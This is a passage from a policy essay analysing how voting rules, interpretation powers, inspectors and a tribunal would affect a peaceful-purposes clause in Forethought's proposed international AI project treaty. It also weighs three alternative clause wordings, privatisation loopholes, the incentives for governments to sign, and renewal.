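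In Forethought's main proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it would need at least five other founders and another 14.7 per cent of the votes. The other eight founders together have 15 per cent, which is just enough. Nobody could amend the treaty without the United States, because everyone else together holds only 48 per cent.

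The treaty text in Forethought's appendix drops the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then get the extra 14.7 per cent it would need from later investors and delete the clause, even if all eight of its original partners objected.

It might not need even those votes. Forethought does not specify whether "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all shares or only of the shares that carry votes. On the second reading, every share without a vote makes the American share of the vote larger:

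| Shares that carry votes | US share of the vote | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 shares |
| 90, if the reserve for countries in good standing cannot vote | 57.8% | 8 shares |
| 77, if companies buy all 23 shares on offer | 67.5% | Nothing |
| 67, if only the founders vote | 77.6% | Nothing |

The United States' 52 shares are exactly two-thirds of 78, so they would exceed two-thirds if fewer than 78 shares carried votes. Investors would buy their 23 shares in stages, so only 77 would carry votes before the first sale, and the United States could amend the treaty alone on the day it opened. A treaty's protection can therefore depend heavily on one undefined fraction. Forethought probably did not intend to give the United States this power, since it calls its proposal rough and wants "meaningful constraints on US power".

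Reinterpreting the clause would be easier than amending it. The appendix lists nine kinds of major decision, including amendments, enforcement, deployment and the release of weights. Interpretation is not on the list, and unlisted decisions need only a simple majority. With 52 per cent of the vote, the United States could therefore decide by itself that "peaceful" includes a military programme. Its allies could argue that interpretation belongs there too, because the list begins with "include", but that is also a question of interpretation, which the United States could settle alone.

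A supermajority rule that protects a clause against amendment can also protect a member that breaks it. A government in breach would not need a formal waiver, because enforcement is a major decision. The other members would need two-thirds of the votes to act, and the United States could block them.

The treaty could fix most of these problems by restoring the founders' test, adding interpretation to the list, and letting a simple majority enforce the clause without counting the accused member's votes. Forethought already proposes letting an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived, so outside experts could also decide what "peaceful" means.

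The original Intelsat had a better rule for important decisions. Its 1964 interim agreement required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, according to Forethought's study of the organisation, so the United States always needed some allies, however large its share became. Members took most decisions unanimously anyway, so an international AI project might rarely use its voting rules, but a peace clause matters most when the strongest member disagrees with the rest.

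### Three clauses under pressure

Suppose that a body like Forethought's adopted one of these three clauses:

- **A general promise:** "The Organisation shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes."
- **A ban on military work:** "The Organisation shall do no work for military requirements."
- **A list with outside checks:** "The Organisation shall not supply models or computing time to armed forces, intelligence agencies or their contractors, train models to select targets, or install models where inspectors cannot examine their use. Independent inspectors may examine all contracts and usage records and shall publish their findings. A tribunal that no government appoints shall decide what this article means."

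The table gives the likely result in four situations that older organisations have faced.

| Situation | General promise | Ban on military work | List with outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new security threat | Members declare defence peaceful | Holds at first, then members seek exceptions | Holds until members openly amend it |
| A dual-use programme | Allowed | Allowed if the customer is civilian | Allowed, but not for military customers |
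| A demand from the strongest member | The member's own votes decide | The member must disguise the request or change the rule | The tribunal refuses, but the member may ignore it |
| Privatisation | Does not bind the buyer | Does not bind the buyer | Does not bind the buyer without an extra sentence |

In the first case, a hostile government uses AI to attack members' power grids. Under the general promise, members could call defensive work peaceful, as ESA's members did. The ban on military work would probably last longer, as Japan's strict definition did. Under the list, the organisation could give a model to power companies, which are not military customers, but not to a military cyber unit trying to stop the attacks.

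Members might have good reasons to want that unit to have it. An emergency exception could allow this for six months if most founders agreed in public, and then lapse automatically. Members could keep renewing the exception, but they would have to defend each renewal.

A dual-use model that finds flaws in hospital software could also find them in an enemy's software. A government could get around the ban on military work by having its interior ministry order the model. The list makes this harder because inspectors would look at who receives the model as well as who ordered it. They would still face awkward cases, such as an aircraft manufacturer that also builds missiles.

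If the strongest member demanded the model for its defence ministry, a tribunal's refusal would not physically stop a government with half the project's computing power on its territory. But the other founders could treat the refusal as the signal to use the kill switches that Forethought wants to give them. Without a ruling, each government would have to decide for itself whether an ally's conduct justified shutting down the project, and few would want to go first.

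The member could also put pressure on the companies that build the model. Under Forethought's proposal, the organisation would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop it. An American contractor would have to obey valid American orders even if the organisation had immunity from national courts. The charter should therefore limit what the contractor can do alone, for example by denying it a complete copy of the weights.

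The tribunal's independence depends on who chooses its members. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the members of their Mission Alignment Board propose their own successors, subject to member governments' approval. This gives continuity but lets governments reject anyone who seems too strict. Brundage suggests leaving some of his project's decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no national or commercial stake. A tribunal could combine the two approaches by drawing names at random from a list of qualified candidates.

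Finally, the members could sell the business. Each clause binds only "the Organisation", which might no longer run any models after the sale. Forethought would require a two-thirds vote to transfer intellectual property to a company, but the vote would not bind the buyer to the clause. Petropoulos and colleagues expect their laboratory to license models and work with spin-off companies routinely, so it would face this problem long before any privatisation.

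Adding one more sentence to the article would help: "Anyone who receives a model accepts this article, and only the tribunal may release them from it." Inmarsat's buyer also accepted a peaceful-purposes duty, but the two parties to the contract could remove it by exchanging a letter.

### Would the strongest governments sign?

A strict clause might keep out the governments whose AI matters most. The United States has objected even to the UN panel, which has no power over anyone and is not allowed to study military AI. According to Inquirer, an American representative named Lovelace said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Lovelace also criticised how the UN chose the panel. The UN's secretary-general replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

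That objection supports both sides. Leaving the military out of the panel's remit did not win American support, so a weak clause does not guarantee that a country will join. But a government that will not accept an advisory panel is even less likely to accept inspectors and a tribunal.

A peace clause also deters governments more when the body controls more AI development. CERN's members gave up very little because they could still do military research at home, and ESA's members could still build their own spy satellites. But Brundage and Forethought want one project to lead the world in advanced AI, and under Forethought's proposal members would need permission to train very large models outside it. If that project could not work for armies, its members' armed forces would have no access to the best AI. The peace clause would then amount to a disarmament treaty, and governments would negotiate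 it as one.

Brundage recognizes part of this problem and suggests separate arms-control agreements for less advanced AI, so that armies could keep some AI under agreed rules. He also proposes conditional commitments, which take effect only once enough other countries have made them. A government could then accept a strict clause without fear of being the only one to disarm. Such commitments work only if members can check that rivals have no secret project.

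A strict clause would also attract some countries. Forethought hopes China will join, but China would have little reason to stop training its own frontier models if the project could arm the United States. Smaller countries that would have to rely on a foreign-controlled model would have the same concern. A European laboratory without the United States could adopt a strict clause more easily, but it would have no say over the leading American companies.

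### Correcting mistakes without losing the clause

Founders may also ban the wrong things, as Hassabis fears. Forethought's treaty would be temporary to avoid locking in major decisions. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Intelsat gives some reason for optimism about this approach. Its interim agreement heavily favoured the United States, which started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. In return for a quick start on these good terms, the United States agreed to renegotiate later. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from an American company.

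A peace clause would be harder to renew. Five years after AGI, the strongest member might have much more to gain from military use than when it signed, and it might need its partners less. In 1973, by contrast, the United States was not being asked to give up a decisive military advantage.

Petropoulos and colleagues would plan for change by agreeing on triggers in advance. For example, if a model passed a certain capability level, the laboratory would have to add particular checks. A peace clause could work similarly, with the inspectors and the tribunal in the main treaty and the list of banned acts in an annex. Members could update the annex as the technology changed, perhaps with the agreement of six of the nine founders and a year's public notice, while changes to the main treaty would need unanimity.

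The founders also need to decide what happens if renewal talks fail, which Forethought's draft does not specify. A government that wants to escape the clause could do so by refusing every new text if the clause expires without an agreement, but would have to persuade the other members if the old clause stays in force until they agree on a new one.
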